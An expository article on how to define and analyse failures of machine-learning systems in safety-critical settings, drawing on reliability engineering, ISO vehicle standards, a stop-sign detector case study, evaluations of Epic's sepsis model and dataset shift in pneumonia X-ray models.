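# Reasoning about failures of machine-learning decision systems in safety-critical uses

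## What a failure analysis is and why machine learning lacked one

A failure analysis is a structured account of the ways a system can go wrong, what would cause each one, how likely it is and what harm would follow. Bridge designers and nuclear engineers have used such analyses for decades. Machine learning, in which developers fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, developed largely without them. In *Tutorial*, a short paper for a conference session on safe and reliable machine learning, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) wrote that the field "fundamentally lacks a framework for reasoning about failures and their potentially catastrophic effects". They were concerned with learned decision systems, whose outputs, such as a diagnosis or a steering command, depend on a model fitted to data. They contrasted machine learning with older engineering disciplines that have had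 to face the safety consequences of their work. Those disciplines all use reliability engineering, which is the practice of making sure that a product performs as intended, without failure and within specified limits.

### Bridges and reactors

For a highway bridge, Caltrans' *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024), a chapter of the California transportation department's design manual, starts from "limit states". These are the conditions past which the bridge no longer does what its designers promised: too much sagging or cracking in ordinary service, crack growth under repeated truck loads, loss of strength or stability, collapse in an earthquake or a ship collision. Designers then treat the load on a part, Q, and the resistance of that part, R, as random quantities, since trucks vary and so does steel. The part fails when R falls below Q. The reliability index β is the average margin between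 the two, divided by the standard deviation of that margin:

$$\beta = \frac{\bar R - \bar Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_Q^2}}$$

American code writers chose a target reliability index of 3.5, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000. According to Aspire (2008), a bridge magazine, this figure applies to a single member. A whole bridge is less likely to fail, because neighbouring girders take up the load as one of them softens.

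The code writers calculated the index for a sample of existing designs and found 3.5 representative of past practice. They did not derive it from counts of collapses, and little data exist on failures of whole bridges. Bridge engineering did have an agreed definition of failure, a model of how failure comes about, and a level of risk that society accepts.

Reactor engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first developed for power plants in the 1970s. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts begin by naming the outcome they want to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the core. They list initiating events, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe, and estimate how often each happens. Then they look for the combinations of further failures, such as a pump and a valve, that would lead from the broken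 pipe to a damaged core. Suppose the pipe breaks once in a thousand years, and the pump and valve both fail in one of every ten thousand breaks. This path damages the core once in ten million years, and the analysts add up the frequencies of all the paths to the same outcome. They pay particular attention to anything that can disable several components at once, and they report a range of values for each outcome because the estimates are uncertain. The uncertainty is fairly small for core damage and largest for health effects, which depend on things like the wind.

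### What a test score leaves out

A typical machine-learning model in 2019 came with a test score instead. Saria and Subbaswamy considered only supervised learning, the kind used in diagnostic image readers and pedestrian detectors. Developers first collect examples labeled with the right answers, such as chest X-rays that radiologists have marked "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The model has parameters, often millions, which are numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the outputs on the training examples are close to the right answers. The developers then run the model on a test set, made up of examples they kept out of training, and report its accuracy, the share it gets right.

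Developers usually split one dataset into a training part and a test part. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, point out that the two parts therefore resemble each other, but that nobody knows how either relates to the data the model will receive in operation. Saria and Subbaswamy cite a pneumonia model that did well on X-rays from the hospital where it was trained but significantly worse at two other hospital networks.

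Even when the test data match the data in use, an average score can hide serious failures. In a hypothetical test set of 900 X-rays from adults and 100 from children, a model that is right on 891 of the adults and 69 of the children has an accuracy of 96%, yet it is wrong about nearly a third of the children. Accuracy also ignores severity. A false alarm leads to a second look and a missed pneumonia may lead to a death, but each lowers accuracy by the same amount. An average also doesn't show whether errors cluster. A pedestrian detector that misses one camera frame in a hundred at random will usually find the person in the next frame, but if the same number of misses comes in long runs, the car may hit someone. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) therefore includes a limit on successive errors, separate from the average failure rate, among the requirements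 one might set for a model. Kuwajima and colleagues, at the car-parts maker DENSO, argue more generally that the worst case matters more than the average in a safety-critical system.

### From fault to harm

Computer engineers have a settled vocabulary for how systems go wrong, much of it from a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, though many errors never become visible outside the system. A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error, and it can lie dormant until something activates it.

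In safety-critical uses, a failure is system behaviour that violates a stated safety requirement. A model error is a wrong output of the model, and it does not always cause a failure. For example, if a car's detector misses a pedestrian in one frame but the tracking software keeps track of the person from the previous frame, the car still brakes and no failure has occurred.

The word "fault" does not fit trained models well. In ordinary software, a fault is typically a mistake that a programmer can find and fix, but a model may misjudge children's X-rays even when its code is correct and its hardware works. Burton uses a better term, *insufficiency*, from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. An insufficiency is a lasting weakness that exists even though nothing is broken, and a *triggering condition* is an input or situation that exposes it.

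ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how often the dangerous event occurs, and their chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. The guide defines *hazard* only as a potential source of harm, which would cover nearly any moving car. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one method of hazard analysis, has a narrower definition that is more useful to a designer: a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings. A car that is too close to the obstacle ahead is in a hazardous state, which brake failure or a distracted driver could cause. Whether anyone gets hurt also depends on the surroundings. If a chemical plant releases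 toxic gas, for example, the wind may carry it away from the town.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions, while safety concerns whether it causes harm. Engineers often confuse the two, and Nancy Leveson opens her case against traditional safety engineering with this confusion in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). In *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she told MIT News that the habit came from working with simple electromechanical systems, which engineers could test exhaustively. They could remove the design errors before use, so only broken parts and operator mistakes remained to cause accidents.

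Her example of reliability without safety is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the spacecraft crashed. A fail-safe design provides safety without reliability. For example, a system that should read every X-ray but passes half of them to a radiologist as too doubtful to call would do its job badly but, delay aside, injure nobody.

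Leveson holds that the lander's software did not fail, since it did what its requirements demanded. Avižienis and colleagues would allow that it did, because in their definition a service also fails when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. For a lander, this is mostly a disagreement about words. It matters in practice for learned systems, because many of them have hardly any written requirements, and Leveson holds that nothing can count as a failure without requirements, stated or at least assumed.

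*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) treats the two terms as interchangeable when the failures in question are safety-relevant, because estimating the probability of those failures takes the same statistical reasoning either way. The difficulty is in deciding which failures are safety-relevant.

### The questions to answer

Nuclear engineers commonly define risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario in which something goes wrong, its likelihood and its consequences. Kaplan and Garrick gave this definition in 1981, and the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* restates it. For a learned decision system, it helps to treat these three parts separately and to add the safeguards and uncertainty that reactor analysts also consider. Automatic emergency braking can serve as the example.

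1. What counts as a failure? Not braking for a person within a stated distance, certainly. Perhaps also braking hard for a shadow.
2. What causes it? The training data may hold few pedestrians at night, or the lens may be dirty.
3. How does it lead to harm? The miss has to last long enough to matter, someone has to be in the car's path, and the driver has to do nothing.
4. How bad can the harm be, and how widespread? Every car in a fleet may run the same model, so one weakness can injure people in many places.
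5. How often does it happen, per mile or per encounter, and in which conditions?
6. What catches it? This could be a radar, an attentive driver, or a monitor that rejects doubtful inputs.
7. How confident may anyone be in the other six answers?

An accuracy figure is a partial answer to the fifth question, valid for data like the test data. It leaves the rest open.

### Why learned systems resist the analysis

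Some of the gap comes from the technology itself. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) compared learned components with the assumptions built into the main safety standard for vehicle electronics. Their findings and Burton's together show four obstacles. First, nobody can write a complete specification of, for example, what a pedestrian looks like, so developers use a training set instead, which is also incomplete. Second, a trained network has no parts with readable functions, and retraining it on slightly different data can arbitrarily change its internal structure. Third, there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, and failures are not spread evenly among them. Fourth, the system's behaviour depends on where the data came from, as with the pneumonia model.

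Salay and colleagues nevertheless concluded that failure analysis itself needed no change. They argued that any problem in training can only show up as an incorrect output for some input, as most software failures already do. The argument holds for tracing a failure's effects, since an engineer can work out what happens when a detector misses a pedestrian without considering how the detector works. But it does not help the engineer find out which pedestrians the detector will miss, or how often, and the four obstacles make that difficult.

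*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) puts more of the blame on habit. It argues that machine-learning developers thought their work was entirely new and so abandoned requirements engineering, the practice of writing down what software must do. Yet operating systems and databases had been surprising their developers for decades. The paper's argument has considerable merit, because developers needed no new science in 2019 to write down that missing a pneumonia is worse than raising a false alarm, or to report results for children separately. Habit seems to explain the missing definitions of failure and severity better than it explains the missing causes and rates.

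"Fundamentally lacks" was also a little strong. Salay and colleagues could already cite work from the 1990s on verifying neural networks, and published criteria for using them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), from Microsoft, counted more than 200 papers in two years on deliberate attacks alone. But the field had no shared framework. Kuwajima and colleagues, also in 2019, found none that was widely accepted, and a review from reliability engineering, *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications* (2020), called for new methods of risk analysis for learned systems.

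Saria and Subbaswamy proposed three principles, all taken from reliability engineering. *Failure prevention* means making failures less likely by working out before deployment how they could arise from the data, changes in the environment, the model or poor reporting. *Failure identification and reliability monitoring* means detecting failures and their causes while the system is in use, for instance by checking each output and rejecting those that look unreliable. *Maintenance* means fixing what has gone wrong. On maintenance they mostly raised questions, including how to detect that a model needs an update and how to update it without making it forget what it had learned.

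Judged against the seven questions, the principles are strong on causes and on what catches a failure, but weak on consequences. The paper opens with catastrophic effects but gives no method for grading severity, tracing how a wrong output leads to an injury, or deciding what rate of failure is low enough.

It was a starting point, and others have since done a good deal of related work. Burton's model traces a failure from gaps in the training data through insufficiency and model error to an unsafe action. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, feed the output of a detector for changed data into a probabilistic model of the whole system's safety, so that the risk estimate updates while the system runs. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt most of the reliability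 engineer's toolkit, from failure mode and effects analysis to field monitoring. The first remaining challenge they list is the lack of an agreed definition of failure. In October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* found that safety requirements were still scattered across regulations, incident reports and people's unspoken expectations, and were rarely complete enough to check a system against.

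## Defining failure without a complete specification

If a failure is behaviour that violates a safety requirement, someone has to state the requirement. A learned system is trained on an incomplete set of labelled examples instead of a full specification, because anyone who could write the complete rule would not need to train a model. The labels give the right answer for each example but don't indicate which wrong answers would be dangerous.

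Engineers can set limits on what a model does even without a complete specification. Burton starts from the instruction "detect a pedestrian in the road", which is too vague to test until engineers decide who counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how well hidden the person may be, and how many frames in a row the model may miss before the car does something unsafe. They can also require that a little sensor noise doesn't change the model's output, or that its confidence scores match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the detections it scores at 0.8 are correct.

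Kuwajima and colleagues propose using the test data as a specification. Before any training, the developer and customer would agree on the conditions the test images must cover and in what proportions. In their example, 40% of the images show fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. Each condition has its own table of required results. The model should recognize 90% of pedestrians on a fine day but only 85% on a fine night, because more people are about in the daytime. This is better than splitting whatever data is available, since the developer and customer have to define the operating domain. But the categories are coarse and leave out conditions such as snow and dusk.

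### The safety contract

Burton puts such limits into the form of a contract between the system and its surroundings:

$$\forall i \in I:\quad A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M_S(i))$$

For every input *i* in the set *I* of possible inputs, if the assumptions *A* hold, the guarantees *G* must hold too. The assumptions might include that the lens is clean and the car is going no faster than 30 mph. The guarantees might include that the learned system, *M_S*, reports a stop sign within a certain distance of its true position. *M_S* consists of the trained model plus any software that checks or corrects its outputs.

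The contract guarantees nothing when its assumptions are false. If they exclude signs covered in snow, a car that drives straight past one still meets the contract. Developers can therefore make a system compliant by narrowing the assumptions, and Burton expects that many applications will need tighter limits on where they operate before anyone can argue convincingly that they are safe. Narrowing the assumptions is legitimate only if they hold in use, which requires separate evidence. Unless the car can detect that it is snowing, it has no way to recognize when its guarantees no longer apply.

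Nobody can check the contract for every input, and any realistic learned system will break it somewhere. Burton's probabilistic version accepts this:

$$P(G \mid A) = \frac{\sum_{i\,:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i,M_S(i))} P_{ODD}(i)}{\sum_{i\,:\,A(i)} P_{ODD}(i)} \;\ge\; AC$$

*P_ODD(i)* is the probability of encountering input *i* in the operating domain, which the car industry calls the operational design domain, or ODD. The denominator adds up the probabilities of all inputs that satisfy the assumptions, and the numerator includes only those for which the system also meets its guarantees. The ratio must be at least *AC*, the acceptance criterion. With a criterion of 0.995, the system may break its guarantees on at most one input in 200.

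Whether a model meets the criterion depends on *P_ODD* as much as on the model itself. Suppose a detector satisfies its guarantees on 99.9% of inputs by day and 99% at night. In a car that does a quarter of its driving at night, the overall rate is 99.675%, which meets the criterion. In a taxi that does half its driving at night, the same detector's overall rate is 99.45%, which doesn't.

According to Burton, nobody can perfectly characterize this distribution for something as complex as automated driving. The inputs that matter most are the triggering conditions. Many of these are rare, and a developer who has never seen a stop sign half hidden by an election poster has no good way to estimate how often one occurs. The distribution also changes. Piatek reported in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 reached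 the United States, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Any failure rate that developers measure therefore approximates the one people will experience, and how closely it does so depends on the testing.

The formula leaves two choices to whoever applies it. It counts every broken guarantee equally, so Burton allows each safety goal to have its own guarantees and criterion. It also doesn't define an "input". For a camera, an input could be a single frame, an approach to one sign, or a whole journey, and the same system can look excellent or dangerous depending on which is counted.

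### Malfunction and insufficiency

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers different ways of breaking such a contract in separate vehicle standards. ISO 26262, which ISO describes as a framework for functional safety, covers hazards from electronic systems that malfunction, meaning that they don't behave as designed. For example, a processor might freeze, or a programming error might swap two labels. The first edition (ISO, 2011), since replaced, expressly excluded a system's "nominal performance", so it didn't cover a detector that works as designed but isn't good enough.

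ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by insufficiencies in a system's performance or specification, and excludes the faults that ISO 26262 already covers. For example, the model may miss a sign because a low sun washes out the image, or because nobody thought to specify the portable signs that road workers hold up. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate abuse or cyberattacks.

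Neither document was written specifically for machine learning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both. It adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a method for deriving their safety requirements, and guidance on data. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 doesn't, such as an engine controller that uses AI to tune performance and doesn't need information about the road. It leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. It also sets no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because, ISO says, the uses are too varied and the technology changes too fast. Each manufacturer has to derive its own requirements and justify them.

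As of December 2026, the current editions for road vehicles are ISO 26262:2018 on functional safety, ISO 21448:2022 on safety of the intended functionality, and ISO/PAS 8800:2024 on AI safety. ISO is revising all three. A new vocabulary for ISO 26262 was in working draft by March 2026, and the revision of ISO 21448 reached that stage in July. In October, ISO registered the first part of a planned ISO 8800 series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, which is to settle the definitions. Work on a technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began only in June.

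Distinguishing malfunctions from insufficient models helps engineers choose a remedy, since they repair a malfunction but have to retrain, restrict or back up an insufficient model. The distinction isn't always sharp. If a labelling team marks yield signs as stop signs, the resulting failure comes from a human mistake, as a bug does, yet the model runs exactly as trained.

### From missed signs to a test score

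*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the derivation for a stop-sign detector. Hawkins, of the University of York, wrote the paper for BSI, the British standards body. It covers only insufficiencies and is an illustration with simplified numbers, but it explains each step clearly enough for a reader to check.

The derivation begins with a safety analysis of the whole vehicle, which sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that limit by the number of signs the car will pass in 1,000 miles gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. For example, if the limit is one miss and the car passes 500 signs, the permitted probability is 1 in 500. This probability depends on where the car drives. A car in a suburb full of four-way stops passes many more signs than one on a motorway, so it needs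 a better detector to meet the same limit.

Hawkins then derives the first safety requirement, which applies to single camera frames. Each sign appears in many frames as the car approaches, and the software that makes the driving decisions needs only enough detections, early enough, for the car to stop comfortably. The requirement is therefore that the detector shall find stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

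At 30 mph a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so a camera taking ten frames a second captures about 60 frames of the sign. If the detector misses 5% of frames at random, it misses about three of the 60, which is harmless. The chance of missing all 60 is around 1 in 10⁷⁸. But a detector that misses every frame of one sign in 20, and no frames of the others, has the same 5% miss rate. Over 500 signs it misses 25 entirely, while the vehicle analysis allowed only one miss.

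The new requirement doesn't preserve the meaning of the original, which concerned signs rather than frames. The two agree only if misses are independent across frames. In a learned system they usually aren't, because whatever hides the sign in one frame, such as a branch or faded paint, is still there a tenth of a second later. Applying the new requirement to each sign separately would rule out missing one sign in twenty, but it would also remove the tolerance of one in 500, since no sign could ever fall below 95%. A requirement that counts approaches would keep the original meaning. One example is that, in all but one approach in 500, the detector shall report the sign in at least ten frames before the car is 50 metres away.

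The 80-metre distance also needs checking because, as Hawkins notes, it rests on assumptions about the car's top speed and its braking in bad conditions. A car can stop gently from 30 mph within 80 metres, but from 60 mph it needs a steady deceleration of about 4.5 metres per second squared, nearly half the acceleration due to gravity, even if it brakes at the first frame. The contract therefore has to list the speed limit among its assumptions, or the guarantee is much weaker than it seems.

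A separate requirement covers false detections, since a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. When there is no sign, the detector must have a more than 99% chance per frame of not reporting one. (The requirement's wording could also mean that the detector must not report a sign with more than 99% confidence, so a developer would have to ask which is meant.) At ten frames a second, a 1% error rate produces a false stop sign every ten seconds on average. The driving software can filter these out by waiting for three detections in a row. If the errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once every 1,000 miles at 30 mph. However, Hawkins mentions that the detector could mistake trees and advertising boards for signs, and an advertising board can cause a false detection in every frame until the car has passed, so the errors may not be independent. A third requirement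 is that the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, so that the car doesn't obey a sign meant for another lane.

### One score for three requirements

Hawkins next combines the three requirements into a metric that machine-learning engineers commonly use, mean average precision. A detector draws a box around each sign it finds and gives the box a confidence score. The box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. *Recall* is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and *precision* is the share of its reported signs that are real. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting a sign raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a perfect score is 1. Mean average precision averages this score over the object classes, though here the only class is stop signs. Hawkins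 requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

That number can't stand in for all three requirements. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 90% of the frames that contain one, places every box perfectly and never raises a false alarm. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90, where the curve ends, so its average precision is exactly 0.90. It passes, yet it violates the requirement of 95% of frames. Raising the limit to 0.95 would help, because average precision can't exceed the highest recall the detector reaches. But the detector may reach that recall only at a very low threshold, where it raises many false alarms. The car has to run at one particular threshold, and average precision doesn't show how the detector performs there because it averages over all thresholds.

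Precision is also a poor measure of false alarms, because it depends on how many images without signs the test set happens to include. If every test image contains a sign, precision gives almost no information about how often the system raises false alarms on roads without signs.

Position is harder still, because the overlap between boxes is measured in pixels and the requirement is in metres. A sign 80 metres away might appear ten pixels wide and ten high. An 11-by-11-pixel box around it still overlaps the true box by more than 80%, which most tests would accept. If the software judges distance from apparent size, it will put the sign about 7 metres too close.

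Hawkins writes that engineers must justify the threshold against all three requirements, and asks them to show that an overlap poor enough to fail the score also breaks the distance limit. They need to show the converse, that every sign placed more than 1.2 metres off fails the score. It is safer to keep the composite score for comparing candidate models and to test each safety requirement separately, at the threshold the car will use.

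The last requirement extends the 0.90 threshold to a list of conditions: four levels each of rain and fog, four glare settings, three levels of ambient light, three degrees of obscuration and three of damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations. Hawkins's dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, or some 1,200 per class, so even an even spread would leave many combinations without a real stop sign. He fills some of the gaps with synthetic images. It also matters whether the detector must reach 0.90 in each condition or only on average across them. Hawkins tests fog alone by adding increasing amounts of artificial haze, and the chosen model maintains 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The engineers must find another safeguard for denser fog or exclude it from the assumptions.

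None of these gaps is unusual. An engineer could find each one by checking by hand the steps Hawkins wrote down, but could not have found any of them if Hawkins had reported only the figure of 0.90.

### When a clinician catches the miss

Whether a stop sign is present has a clear answer, but whether a patient has sepsis can depend on which of several competing definitions is used. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and clinicians may be treating it before the patient meets any of the definitions. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model from Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, that scores inpatients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan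 in 2018 and 2019.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the patients. With its alarm set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of them, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alarms for 6,971 patients, 18% of the total, and only about 12% of those had sepsis. Its AUC, the chance that a random patient with sepsis scored higher than a random patient without it, was 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5.

The more important figure for the hospital is that 183 of the 843 septic patients the model flagged had not received antibiotics in time. Healthcare Innovation reported that "in time" meant before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. Clinicians had treated the other 660 in time without needing the alert. Overall, the model flagged 38 patients for each one whom staff were treating late or not at all.

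Epic told TechTarget that clinicians already recognize many septic patients. A spokesperson said the model is meant to find the ones who are harder to recognize, and that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. Epic has a point. If the safety requirement is that every septic patient gets antibiotics within three hours, then missing a patient whom a doctor treats in time is a model error but not a failure. However, if Epic leaves those misses out of the count, it must also leave out most of the model's successes, because they were alerts about patients already on antibiotics and so prevented no failures.

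*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice matters, using 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital. The model's sensitivity was 79% when every score up to discharge counted, 38% when only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis counted, and 20% when scores from after clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment were also excluded. In the last case its AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from clinicians already suspecting it.

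Michigan was not an outlier. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results for 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The AUCs were nearly as high, at 0.80 to 0.90, when they counted only scores from before clinicians had recognized the sepsis. The second version improves on the first, which more than 100 organizations were still using in August 2025, but staff would still face many alerts. With the threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients, they would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that follows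 within twelve hours.

The new version also depends on an assumption that belongs in a safety contract. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who became septic within that hour without a blood count. These made up 10% to 30% of septic patients, depending on the site. The exclusion is fair when evaluating the model, but a hospital using it would still lack a reliable alert for these patients.

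Like the choice between frames and signs, evaluating a medical model involves a choice between scoring it per patient and per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both for the second version of the sepsis model, using the same 31,951 hospitalizations. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. They consider the per-patient AUC biased upward, partly because it uses the highest score from a short window before onset for septic patients but from the whole stay for everyone else.

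Even the number of cases depends on how sepsis is defined. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 evaluation's authors said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was imprecise. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and found 2,366, 3,881 or 5,832 cases. The AUC of a locally trained second version of the model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A patient who counts as a missed case under one definition may not count as a case under another.

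If the model misses a case but a clinician catches it, the hospital as a whole has not failed, provided that the catch comes soon enough. A requirement should specify how soon. Dutta and colleagues cite a 4% rise in mortality for each hour of delay in treatment. MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system, ran a randomized trial of a sepsis warning system with nearly 600 emergency patients. Flagged patients got antibiotics significantly faster when staff could see the alert than when it was hidden. Most of these patients might have been treated without the alert, but later.

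Every miss should be recorded as a model error, even if clinicians catch it. Catching it depends on the clinicians' own checks, which may weaken if staff begin to take the absence of an alarm as a sign that the patient is well. A hospital that logs only uncaught misses would not learn of the model's weakness until its clinicians were too busy to compensate for it.

The count of missed cases may leave out the worst ones. The four-system study defines a patient as septic only if someone ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it excludes patients whom clinicians never suspected of having an infection. If neither the model nor the staff ever identifies a septic patient, the data record that patient as not having sepsis and the absence of an alert as correct.

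## How flaws in data and models lead to harm

Preventing further model errors requires tracing each error back to whatever in the data or design made it possible, and forward to whatever should have caught it. Burton provides a causal model for this. It begins with a cause, such as a training set with few pictures of people at night. The cause leads to an insufficiency in the trained model, which recognizes people poorly in the dark. The insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition exposes it, such as a man in a dark coat crossing an unlit road. The model then makes an error and detects no one on the road. The error becomes a failure if the car does something unsafe because later processing didn't compensate for the error, as it could by comparing the camera's output with the radar's.

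In the older chain described by Avižienis and colleagues, a fault leads to an error, which leads to a failure. Burton keeps the central idea that engineers can either remove the cause or block the path from it to the failure, and mainly changes the start of the chain. A trained network has no faulty line of code, so Burton splits the fault into something developers can find outside the model (the missing pictures) and something they can measure in its behaviour (the poor detection rate at night). Burton also has engineers look for the trigger separately, because it usually lies in the surroundings, such as the weather or somebody's clothes.

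Burton applies the model to a pedestrian detector. For each type of error, a table lists an insufficiency, a cause, a remedy at design time and a remedy during operation. But it gives no remedy during operation for objects that the detector puts in the wrong class. For false alarms caused by a shift in the data, it gives no remedy at design time, only a check for unfamiliar inputs once the system is running. Both gaps could be filled, since researchers had already proposed a design-time method for handling shift, and Uber found a remedy for wrong classes after a fatal crash in Arizona.

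The link from cause to insufficiency is the least certain. Nobody can calculate how well a detector will work from the number of night pictures in its training data. Burton wants researchers to test such links empirically as well as relying on engineers' judgement.

### Kinds of cause

Saria and Subbaswamy divide the sources of failure into four groups: bad or inadequate data, differences between the training environment and the environment where the system is used, model errors, and poor reporting. A dataset with few children in it is inadequate, and developers can fix it by collecting more data on children. Bad data lack the information needed for the prediction, as when someone tries to predict people's behaviour from photographs of their faces, so collecting more won't help. Model errors include false assumptions, such as treating patients from the same neighbourhood as unrelated samples,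 and fragility, where a tiny change to the input flips the output.

Poor reporting leads people to use a model for something its developers never intended. It is hard to place in Burton's chain because it changes which triggering conditions the model is exposed to without weakening the model. For example, a patient's risk depends on whether the nurse on duty has heard Epic's advice about first-hour scores, even though the sepsis model is the same either way.

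*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* sorts failures by intent, into eleven kinds of attack and six kinds of accident. In one attack it describes, researchers added malicious records to the training data of a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. When these records made up 8% of the data, the dose changed by 75% for half of the patients. Another team built a street-sign classifier that labeled stop signs as speed limits only when a particular sticker was on the sign, so it would have passed an ordinary test. Seven of the eleven kinds of attack require no unauthorized access, because the attacker only has to send unusual inputs or contribute data.

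The six accidental categories include shifts in the data, common corruptions such as fog, and testing in unrealistic conditions. This works as a checklist but not as a way to trace a failure, because the categories belong to different steps of Burton's chain. Fog is a triggering condition, while unrealistic testing leaves errors for users to discover but doesn't produce them. Some of the attacks, such as copying a model by sending it many queries, wouldn't cause an accident.

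Intent matters when someone estimates how often a failure will occur. Fog occurs only as often as the weather brings it, but an attacker who finds a trigger for a failure can use it every day. A failure rate measured on ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to how often a system will fail under attack.

### X-rays from three hospital systems

In medicine, the most closely studied cause is dataset shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* lists changes in clinical protocols, seasonal variation and errors among its sources in health data. The pneumonia model that Saria and Subbaswamy cited comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the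 US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one type of neural network on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and tested each version on X-rays it had not seen. The table shows each version's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested in Indiana |
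|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Models trained only at NIH or only at Mount Sinai did significantly worse at the other site. They did not do significantly worse in Indiana, so Saria and Subbaswamy overstated the finding when they wrote that performance dropped significantly at two other networks. But Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a moderate drop.

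A model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH, had an AUC of 0.733 at one and 0.805 at the other, but 0.931 on the two sets pooled. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. About nine in ten of the pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, and eight in ten of the other X-rays came from NIH. Zech and colleagues showed that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled set.

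Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right.

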